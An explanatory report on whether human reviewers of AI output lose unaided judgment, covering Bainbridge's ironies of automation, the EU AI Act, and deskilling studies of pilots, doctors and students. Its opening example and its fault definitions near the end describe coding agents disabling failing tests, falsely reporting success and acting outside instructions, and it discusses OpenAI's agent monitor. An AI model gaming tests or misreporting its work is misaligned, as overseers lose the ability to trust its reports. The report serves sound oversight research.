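# Testing whether human overseers of AI keep their unaided judgment over time

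## What unaided judgment is and why oversight depends on it

Human oversight of AI means that people check what an AI system produces or does, and step in when it goes wrong. Overseers increasingly get help from other AI systems, which summarize long records, score them for risk or propose a verdict. Unaided judgment is how well overseers judge without that help. It matters because the help sometimes fails, and an overseer who cannot judge without it has little to check it against.

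Suppose a company uses AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as repairing software, largely on their own. A reviewer there opens a log of several hundred actions that one agent took over three hours, along with an AI-written summary and a risk score of 2 out of 100. The summary describes a routine repair. But more than halfway through the log, the agent switched off a test that kept failing and then reported that all tests passed. Neither the summary nor the risk score reflects this. If the summary tool were down that day, the reviewer would have only the log. In both cases, catching the fault depends on whether the reviewer can read the log and recognize what is wrong.

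An *overseer* is a person whose job is to judge whether an AI system's output or conduct is acceptable. *Assistance* is any AI-made aid to that judgment, and *aided performance* is how well the overseer judges with the aid. *Unaided judgment* is how well the same person judges new cases when a specified form of assistance is removed and other specified resources are allowed. The cases must be new so that the overseer can't answer from memory. A test must specify which assistance it removes because nobody reads agent logs without any tools. For example, an overseer might lose the AI-made summary and score but keep text search and the company's rules. The same person can therefore judge well without the score but poorly without the summary.

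Whether overseers need unaided judgment depends on how their oversight is meant to reduce harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways. A person can take over when the AI fails (handover), spot bad behavior and decide whether to override it (error detection), or work with the AI so that the pair does better than either alone (synergy). If synergy is the only aim, aided performance is the right thing to measure, and losing unaided skill is much like forgetting long division when you own a calculator. But handover and error detection require the person to contribute something the machine did not, so unaided judgment matters for them even if assistance is nearly always available.

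The assistance may also become less dependable. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on interviews with 25 experts and a literature review. It concludes that current oversight methods work largely well but depend on properties of today's models that are likely to erode, such as reasoning written out in readable text. This forecast is about AI systems rather than people, but much of the help overseers now get depends on the same properties.

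### Hits and false alarms

An overseer can err by passing a faulty case or flagging a sound one. The *hit rate* is the share of faulty cases the overseer flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound cases the overseer flags. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer judges 200 logs with the summary and score, then 200 comparable new logs without them. Each set contains 40 faulty logs and 160 sound ones.

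| | Faulty logs flagged (of 40) | Hit rate | Sound logs flagged (of 160) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With summary and score | 36 | 90% | 8 | 5% |
| Without them | 22 | 55% | 24 | 15% |

It takes both rates to describe a reviewer. Someone who flags every log has a perfect hit rate and is no use to anybody. The plain percentage of correct answers can mislead too. Without help this reviewer is right on 158 logs out of 200, or 79%, while a person who approved everything unread would be right on 160. (A measure called sensitivity, or d′, combines the two rates into one number.)

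The aided scores in the top row of the table are compatible with almost any unaided scores in the bottom row. Suppose the tool alone would flag the same 36 faulty logs and the same 8 sound ones. A reviewer who copied its verdict every time would flag 90% of the faulty logs and 5% of the sound ones without being able to read a log at all. An expert who read each log closely and happened to agree with the tool would get the same scores. Aided performance measures the person and the tool together, so it does not show how much the person contributed.

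### Performance today and learning that lasts

Even the part of a good score that comes from the person's own ability may not last. Psychologists who study learning have long distinguished what people can do during practice from what they retain. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) uses "performance" for temporary changes measurable during practice or just after it, and "learning" for relatively permanent changes that support retention and *transfer*, the use of what was learned on cases that differ from the practiced ones.

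Well-known experiments that they review show that learning can continue without any visible change in performance. In 1929 Krueger had people study word lists until they could recall every word. One group stopped there, and the other continued for the same number of trials again. Both groups had reached a perfect score, but the second group remembered more on tests up to 28 days later. In 1930 Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze daily for 17 days and gave one group no food at the goal until day 11. Until then, those rats made as many errors as rats that never got food. Once the food appeared, their errors fell at once to about the level of rats that had found food there from the start, which showed that they had already been learning the maze.

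Soderstrom and Bjork also report that people tend to judge how much they have learned by how well they perform during practice, and that this performance is a poor guide. An overseer's confidence is therefore also weak evidence of their unaided judgment.

Word lists and mazes are very different from agent logs, and neither experiment involved a tool that did part of the work, so these studies do not show that AI summaries leave reviewers worse off. But the same rule of measurement applies to reviewers: to find out what someone will be able to do next month without help, one has to test them after a delay and without help.

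### Bainbridge's argument

The classic reason for expecting a loss comes from industrial control rooms. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered plants in which a computer runs the process and a human operator watches it, ready to take over in abnormal conditions. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest. What remains is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.
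2. Taking over requires manual skill, and skill fades without use. A once experienced operator who has only been watching may now be an inexperienced one. Yet a takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, so it calls for more skill than ordinary running did.
3. Finding the fault requires knowledge of how the process behaves. People recall knowledge readily if they use it often, and they build it by acting and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practice does not replace this. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the first people to monitor automated plants, who had once run them by hand, were living on skills that their successors would never acquire.
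4. Good decisions also depend on a picture of what the process is doing at the moment, part of what Bainbridge calls "working storage." Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control in order to build it up. An operator who must act suddenly has to do without.
5. Watching does not keep people ready. Even a motivated person cannot attend properly for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, and then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a written record is a weak remedy, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.
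6. The company put the computer in because it does the job better than the operator. The operator cannot check its decisions one by one as they happen and can only ask whether they look acceptable. If human judgment was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear what the operator should judge them by.

The conclusion is that the most successful automated systems, the ones that rarely need a human, may need the most spending on human training.

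Bainbridge offers an argument supported by a few studies, with examples from process plants and flight decks. Some of it does not apply to AI oversight, since reading a log does not require the manual skill of adjusting a control valve. The points about diagnostic knowledge and about checking a machine that outperforms its checker apply much more directly. Bainbridge also allows an exception where alarms are frequent, because operators then get plenty of experience in their ordinary work. A reviewer who reads dozens of suspicious logs a day is in a similar position and may lose little judgment, at least about the kinds of fault that appear in the queue.

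In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the argument to AI agents and hold that "oversight degrades the overseer." They rely partly on users' own reports and on research from other fields. They consider the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorize. This is a good reason to think agents are harder to oversee, but it doesn't show that overseers get worse at it over time, which would require measuring the same skill before and after.

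### Lost skill, deference and lost context

Suppose the reviewer in the opening example approves the log with the disabled test. The approval could have at least three explanations, and they call for different remedies.

The reviewer may be unable to recognize a disabled test as a fault. If they once had this ability and lost it through lack of use, this is *skill decay*. They may also never have had it. Mitchell and colleagues worry about people who learn a job with AI from the start and never build the foundations. A single low score is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

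A reviewer may also be able to recognize the fault at once but miss it because they see a risk score of 2 and skim. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely automatically, or too heavily, on a system's output. An opinion article, the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time even though they had the information needed to catch an automation error in front of them. That figure isn't evidence that the pilots had forgotten how to read their instruments. According to Mitchell and colleagues, people are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

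The reviewer may instead know faults well and distrust the score, but join at action 300, when the agent asks for permission to continue, with no idea of what came before. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. The reviewer lacks situation awareness, a grasp of what is going on, which corresponds to Bainbridge's working storage. Given time with the full log, the reviewer can regain that awareness, but time alone will not restore a lost skill.

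An unaided test gives the reviewer a complete new log and enough time to read it, without the summary or the score. Reviewers whose problem was deference should do well because they have nothing to defer to, and those who lacked context should do well because the full log supplies it. Reviewers who lack the skill will still miss the disabled test. The unaided test therefore comes close to measuring skill alone, so passing it doesn't guarantee that someone will resist a wrong summary at work. In practice the problems overlap, since people who are unsure of their own reading have more reason to go along with the score.

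### Where people still judge AI behavior in 2026

Rating outputs is one part of oversight that depends on human judgment. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, though Mitchell and colleagues note a shift toward feedback from AI. They also say poor judgment could reinforce itself, because if tired people approve whatever reads fluently, training on those approvals favors confident summaries that are easy to skim.

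AI systems now also do much of the searching for bad behavior. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes AI judges that look through conversations in which the user's mood worsened. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. Some of the problems the judges identified seemed imperceptible to human users. A person without help might miss such problems every time because they are hard to detect, not because the person's judgment has decayed.

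People also read logs that an AI system has selected. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that an OpenAI model reads the sessions of the company's own coding agents after they end, including the agents' reasoning, and sends suspicious ones to people. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, gives the company's figures for the monitor's first five months, up to March 2026. The monitor analyzed tens of millions of agent runs and raised about 1,000 alerts that required human review, many of them from deliberate tests. It therefore sent reviewers fewer than one run in ten thousand.

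The monitor may well flag the right cases. According to LLMBase, a site that covers AI news, OpenAI found that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported on their own, plus others they had not. But employees cannot report a fault that nobody noticed, so the comparison does not count faults that both they and the monitor missed. Reviewers also get practice only on the cases the monitor flags.

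Ordinary users of agents do much of the remaining oversight. Agents ask them for permission, and after approving enough of these requests, users stop paying close attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. They also report that experienced developers reviewing code treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. A reviewer who made the second assumption would have missed the disabled test. Researchers who hand experiments to agents have a similar job when they check the results and the write-up.

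### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. These rules would not normally cover a laboratory's review of its own coding agents, but they describe in some detail what an overseer should be able to do.

Article 14 is addressed to providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must supply the system in a form that enables overseers to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

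- understand its capacities and limits and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene in its operation or stop it

Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

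Neither article sets a level of competence, a way to test it, or an interval for retesting, and neither mentions maintaining it. A regulator could read "necessary competence" as a continuing requirement, since oversight has to last as long as the system is in use, but the wording leaves this open. An overseer can also be aware of automation bias and still be unable to judge a case without the tool. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Practice may be even looser. The privacy professionals' association IAPP reports that teams tend to point to an organizational chart and assume it satisfies Article 26.

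In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. The official text, on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, does not change the wording of Articles 14 or 26. It rewrites Article 4, on staff knowledge of AI in general, so that organizations must take measures to support that knowledge but need not guarantee any specific level of it in any individual. This does not lower the standard in Article 26 or help define it. The amendments also allow the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14, for AI in certain regulated products whose own safety rules already protect people at least as well.

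The Omnibus also postponed the application dates. Under the amended text (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*), both articles apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives the same dates and attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Only one of those standards had appeared by then, and it covers quality management at companies that provide AI systems.

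## Evidence that automation and AI help weaken later unaided performance

Bainbridge reasoned that people who watch a machine do their work lose the ability to do it themselves. Researchers have since tested pilots, doctors, programmers and students without the automation or AI they had been using. Many of these tests found weak unaided performance and some found no change. Very few could show that anyone had lost a skill they once had.

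### Skill lost and skill never formed

If an experienced reviewer of agent logs caught 70% of faulty logs before AI summaries were introduced and now catches 55% without them, that reviewer has lost skill. A new reviewer who has used summaries since the first day might also catch 55% without them, but have improved from 40%. If a colleague who learned the job by reading full logs now catches 70%, the new reviewer has missed out on 15 points of skill without losing any.

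To show that people lost skill by using an aid, researchers need their unaided scores on comparable cases from before and after they used it. They also need scores from similar people who went without the aid over the same period, because a change in the cases or the workload could lower everyone's scores. To show that an aid keeps skill from forming, researchers can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without it and then test everyone without it. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, warns against confusing the two results, because people who practiced with AI may do worse than people who practiced alone and still be no worse than when they started.

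The remedies also differ. Refresher practice may be enough for the experienced reviewer, but the new reviewer needs training they never got on the job.

### Airline pilots without their automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA flight simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the plane's position and steers it along a programmed route. A copilot working with the researchers carried out orders but offered no advice.

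The researchers first tested how well pilots flew by hand. The pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand with a display that showed them how to steer, then by hand using only the basic instruments. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed, more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or well off course.

| Assigned target missed | Autopilot | By hand, steering cues on | By hand, instruments only |
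|---|---|---|---|
| Course, on arrival | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Speed, on arrival | 4 of 48 (8%) | 11 of 48 (23%) | 7 of 48 (15%) |
| Altitude, on arrival | 1 of 48 (2%) | 5 of 48 (10%) | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| Speed, after an abandoned landing | not flown | 12 of 32 (38%) | 2 of 32 (6%) |

Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practiced with both the autopilot and the steering cues off. Even so, the differences on arrival were not statistically significant, and the worst result, 38%, came with the steering cues on. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' hand control skills were mostly intact but somewhat rusty.

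Navigation was much weaker. The pilots had to find their way by radio beacons and paper charts, without the flight management computer. All 16 had trained thoroughly in this but no longer practiced it.

| Navigation task without the computer | Errors |
|---|---|
| Hold the assigned speed | 0 of 32 |
| Tune a radio beacon | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Reach the assigned altitude | 5 of 32 (16%) |
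| Stay above the minimum altitude for the approach | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Fly the published heading after an abandoned landing | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| Identify the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 (44%) |

One of the 16 pilots completed the sequence without any of these errors. Almost all the pilots remembered how to work the radio equipment, but they made mistakes when they had to consult the chart, work out where the aircraft was and decide what came next, tasks the computer normally did for them.

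The researchers had secretly switched off the system that would have announced instrument faults, and they then introduced three. The altimeter lagged, the heading indicator gave a skewed reading, and finally a blockage made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong.

| What the 16 pilots did | Lagging altimeter | Skewed heading | False airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 (100%) | 15 (94%) | 16 (100%) |
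| Cross-checked other instruments | 11 (69%) | 10 (63%) | 15 (94%) |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 (81%) | 9 (56%) | 15 (94%) |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 (75%) | 6 (38%) | 15 (94%) |

Nearly all the pilots noticed each fault. When the altimeter or heading indicator was faulty, a correct reading was available elsewhere in the cockpit, but about a third of the pilots did not visibly look for it. In the airspeed failure, almost all eventually worked out the problem, but by then half had set off the stall warning at least four times. Pilots who had practiced with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

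About every two minutes, except during the instrument failures, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the computer handled navigation and 5% of the time when they did it themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of .56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (.76). Hand-control errors showed no such link. Casner and colleagues take this to mean that people keep their cognitive skills if they follow along while the automation works. That is plausible, but with 16 pilots, the true correlation for navigation errors could be anywhere from about .1 to .8. Another possible explanation is that inattentive people navigate badly whatever they did on earlier flights.

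The study has no baseline and no control group. All the pilots had once learned to navigate by beacon, so they more likely lost the skill than never had it, but nobody knows how well they would have done 20 years earlier. The contrast between hand control and navigation also depends on how hard the researchers made each task. Hand control does suffer from disuse. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a test of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent practice predicted the quality of a manual approach better than total flying experience did.

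### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a trial at four Polish centers, which from late 2021 switched an AI tool on or off at random according to the date. It compares examinations without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

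Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

This adenoma detection rate differs from a hit rate because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed. It also falls if fewer patients have adenomas, so a change in the mix of patients is a serious rival explanation. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, and included more men, which raises it. Adjustment can account for these differences but not for unrecorded ones, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 35% of patients before and 40% after. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening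 program on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centers used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists.

The suspension also changed the workload. The centers performed 795 eligible examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, counting those with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Venet Osmani argued that fatigue or haste could account for the lower detection rate. Budzyń and colleagues could not check this because they had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel.

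Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they had changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggested that doctors used to the tool may be less motivated and less focused without it. In a letter published under the study's title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) instead proposed "skill reallocation", in which doctors rely on the tool to spot growths and turn their attention to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They argued that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the tool is off or wrong. They recommended regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In the same exchange of letters, Budzyń's group described its study as designed to generate hypotheses.

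In the original paper, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days with AI, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. This difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A change in the patients or the workload could explain it, since that would affect days with and without AI alike. A loss of skill that the tool only partly made up for could also explain it. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the tool, and such a group would have helped to separate these explanations.

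### Later colonoscopy studies

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. Two larger studies found no decline.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. (Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.) Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

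| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Neither group's performance differed significantly between the periods before and after AI. Pedersen and colleagues attribute the contrast with the Polish results to timing. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A drop that occurs only while people alternate between working with and without the tool, and disappears once they stop using it, would not be a lasting loss of skill.

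However, the Norwegian result does not rule out a decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and an average of 17 months passed between their examinations before AI and those after it, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. The outcome excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it could not show a decline in spotting them.

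Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied one Japanese center for three years. Half of its examination rooms had an AI tool, and the researchers compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 matched examinations without it. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who started with low rates stayed about the same. Like the Polish doctors, they alternated between working with and without AI, so the result counts against Pedersen's explanation, or at least against its applying everywhere. But the study was not randomized, and three years of experience could have offset some loss of skill.

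A letter about the Japanese data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found significantly more large adenomas and more cancers in the rooms without AI. It suggests that the tool draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. That would be a problem with aided performance and does not show a loss of unaided skill, but it does show how much the conclusion can depend on which findings are counted. In the Polish study, the average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), although such growths were rare in both periods.

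The colonoscopy studies give little support to the claim that experts quickly and permanently lose their detection skill, but they don't rule out a moderate loss. The Polish arrangement is the relevant one for AI oversight when reviewers have a summary tool on most days but must sometimes work without it, and the evidence on that arrangement is mixed.

### Experiments on learning and practicing with AI

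Random assignment avoids most of the problems with patients and workload, because people with and without AI do the same tasks over the same period. Most of the randomized experiments involve people learning or practicing something, so they are mainly evidence about failure to develop skills rather than loss of existing ones.

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) of the AI company Anthropic. They gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task using a programming library the engineers did not know. Everyone could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant users did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) puts the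 gap at about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large. It adds that the AI users did not finish significantly faster and that those who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

The engineers had never used the library before, so this is a clear case of skill not forming rather than skill being lost. Because the quiz came right after the task, it does not show how the two groups would have compared a month later, or whether the AI users would have caught up with more practice.

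Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied about 1,000 high-school math students. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better during practice than students without it, but 17% worse on an exam that all students took unaided.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested a skill people already had. Adults recruited online solved fraction problems, and some of these adults had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the AI the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. After 12 problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone solved three more problems alone. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

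Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in that experiment. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. In the control group this removed people who were bad at fractions, but people who were just as bad could stay in the AI group by copying answers. A second experiment, with 585 participants in the final sample, based exclusions on an unaided test at the start. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The second result is the better estimate. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, also found worse performance and more giving up after the AI was removed.

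Later performance seemed to depend on how people used the AI. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. These participants solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and the few who had ignored the AI solved 89%. The groups had done about equally well on the opening test, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the more motivated ones may have asked for fewer answers.

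Liu's second experiment is unusual in having both an unaided test beforehand and a control group, which are both needed to show a loss. But it lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for anyone to forget how to multiply fractions. The participants had missed some practice, and some had become less willing to try. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so people who skipped a problem were choosing not to attempt it. The experiment did not test whether such effects add up over months of work.

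One large study of students covers a longer period. Strömberg and colleagues (2026), whose working paper Trattner summarizes, analyzed 30 months of records from 26,811 Chinese secondary students. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. Nobody assigned the students to use AI, so the estimate depends on the assumption that early adopters would otherwise have developed like later ones.

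### Checking news items over four weeks

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) used the task closest to an overseer's. Over a month, 67 people judged whether news items, each a headline with an image, were real or AI-generated. In every session they first rated some items alone, then discussed those items with a chatbot that searched the web and argued for the correct answer, and finally judged new items without the chatbot.

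Accuracy rose by 21% on average while the chatbot was helping. When participants judged new items alone right afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start, mostly because they got worse at recognizing fakes. If fakes count as the faulty cases, the participants' hit rate fell.

The study also measured unaided judgment at the start of each session, when people rated items before the chatbot joined in. The accuracy of these ratings did not change significantly over the month. If people had lost the ability to recognize fakes, it should have declined too. A simpler explanation is that people are less inclined to check the next few items themselves after a conversation in which the chatbot does the checking, and that this effect grew over the weeks. The researchers, however, think the chatbot's help may degrade people's ability in the long run.

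Chance could also explain the decline. Each person judged only four new items per session, so a few difficult ones could shift the average. Trattner also notes that no group did the same task for four weeks without AI. Such a group might have become bored and declined too.

The disagreement between the two measures is useful for testing overseers. The same person may score differently at the start of a shift than right after an hour of work with the AI summary, and both results would be correct.

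### Studies that found no harm

Some experiments found no later decline in unaided performance. Karny and colleagues (2024) gave people AI help with a task that required a series of decisions in a changing situation. By Trattner's account, the help improved performance while it was available, and afterwards the researchers detected neither a loss of skill nor any lasting benefit. This is evidence against the view that every use of AI weakens people's skills, but it doesn't establish that the effect was zero. As Trattner explains, to show that two groups perform equally well, researchers must decide in advance how small a difference would be negligible and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

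The form of the help appears to matter. Bastani and colleagues also tested a guided version of the AI tutor, and students who practiced with it largely avoided the harm seen with unrestricted access. That comparison was randomized, so it is better evidence than the results for hint-seekers in Liu's experiment, who had chosen to ask for hints. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Trattner, people recommended exercises with the help of AI explanations. They did better on their own immediately afterwards if the explanations had been contrastive, comparing one option with another, than if they had covered only one option.

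*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at the colonoscopy records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI had better results in later independent work. With so few doctors, differences between individuals could explain this.

These results suggest why the findings vary. People did worst when the AI gave them a finished answer and they no longer had to do the step that the later test required, and better when they still had to do that step themselves. A risk score or a suggested verdict on an agent log is a finished answer, whereas a tool that marks the 20 actions most worth reading leaves the judgment to the reviewer. It would be reasonable to expect more harm from the score, but these experiments involved neither kind of tool.

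### No measurements of AI overseers over time

None of the studies described here tested, over months, the unaided judgment of people who rate AI outputs, probe AI models for weaknesses (red-teaming) or review agent logs. Gan and Gan, one of whom works at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reviewed the evidence from colonoscopy and aviation in September 2026. They concluded that it documents weaker unaided performance but does not isolate the cause. They also concluded that nobody had shown how a change in practice affects a checker's later ability to detect errors alone. They propose a study linking records of people's work to repeated tests.

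In one illustration from a mathematical model, an organization with an excellent automated checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works. Because the checker is so good, the organization stops paying for human practice, and its people detect 21.5% of errors when the checker first fails. An organization with a poorer checker detects 86.8% in normal times and 75.0% after a failure. In the model, a better tool can leave an organization detecting fewer errors when the tool fails, even if its managers foresee the loss of skill. The model does not measure how much skill real reviewers lose.

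The evidence from other fields therefore applies to AI oversight only to a limited extent. The programming experiment is fairly close, since reviewers of coding agents also have to find errors in code they did not write. It supports Mitchell and colleagues' worry about people who learn a job with AI from the start. For experienced reviewers, the support consists of an analogy with pilots and a disputed result from Poland. Liu and colleagues also supplied their AI with the right answers, and Rani and colleagues removed the items that their chatbot had misjudged. Overseers work with tools that are sometimes wrong, a difference that could work in either direction. Catching those errors might keep overseers in practice, but a tool that is hardly ever wrong would give them little chance to do so.

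### Why diagnosis should come first in a test

This evidence suggests that a test of unaided judgment, which cannot cover everything an overseer does, should prioritize diagnosis (working out what went wrong and what it implies) over routine procedure. The pilots in Casner's study could still tune a radio and hold a speed, but many could not say where they were on the approach or which instrument to trust. The engineers who had learned with AI were weakest at diagnosing errors. For a log reviewer, routine procedure would include opening the log, finding the test results and filling in the report form. Diagnosis would include recognizing that "all tests passed" means little if the agent switched off the test that had been failing.

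Routine skills can fade too. Scientific American reports a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When the company took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The test should therefore also include procedures that reviewers would perform only during an outage.

The pilots' results are also a reason to score the steps of a diagnosis separately. In the heading failure, 15 of the 16 pilots said something was wrong, 10 cross-checked another instrument and 9 identified the fault. Nearly all of them would have passed a test that measured only whether they noticed a problem.

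## Defining the judgment to be tested and writing the cases

Suppose a company has 20 people who review the logs of its coding agents. They normally work with an AI-written summary and a risk score. Without that help, they flag 50% of the faulty logs and 5% of the sound ones. Gan and Gan use the same two rates in one of their numerical illustrations.

These rates mean little until the company has decided what counts as a fault, what the reviewers may use, and how to determine which logs are faulty. With more obvious faults or a better search tool, the same 20 people might have caught 80%. The company will also need new cases, no harder than the old ones, to find out next year whether the reviewers have become worse at catching faults.

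### Naming the fault

"Bad behavior" is too broad to test. Gan and Gan recommend starting from a specific class of error that the organization must detect. The company might choose three:

- **False report of success:** the agent tells the user that work is finished or checked when the log shows otherwise.
- **Hidden test failure:** the agent disables, skips or rewrites a failing test so that the failure no longer shows.
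- **Action outside instructions:** the agent does something that its instructions or the company's rules forbid, even if the result is good.

The classes can overlap. For example, an agent that switches off a failing test and then reports that all tests passed commits the first two faults.

Each class needs a definition that settles borderline cases. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the AI research organization Transluce, defines false reports of success in detail, under the name overselling. An agent oversells if its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is materially better, more complete or better checked than the log supports, when an accurate report would have been easy to give. It may claim certainty it does not have, leave errors out of its summary, or claim to have done something it never did. A caveat excuses the agent only if it names the specific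 gap, such as "I couldn't test the page in a browser". A general invitation to report problems does not qualify.

Some cases are still hard to judge even then. In one of Transluce's examples, an agent added a link to a website's menu and listed the link as verified. It had never seen the menu, which was behind a login page, but it had written the link itself and the new version had gone live without errors. Transluce counts this as overselling but labels it a "tough call."

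The same log can be faulty under one reasonable definition and sound under another. An agent might announce that all tests pass, then admit three messages later that one failed, and fix it. Under Transluce's rule the log is faulty, because a later correction does not erase a misleading claim. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had people judge whether simulated customer-service agents had complied with company policy based on how things stood at the end, ignoring missteps that the agents had corrected. Under a similar rule for test reports, this log would be sound.

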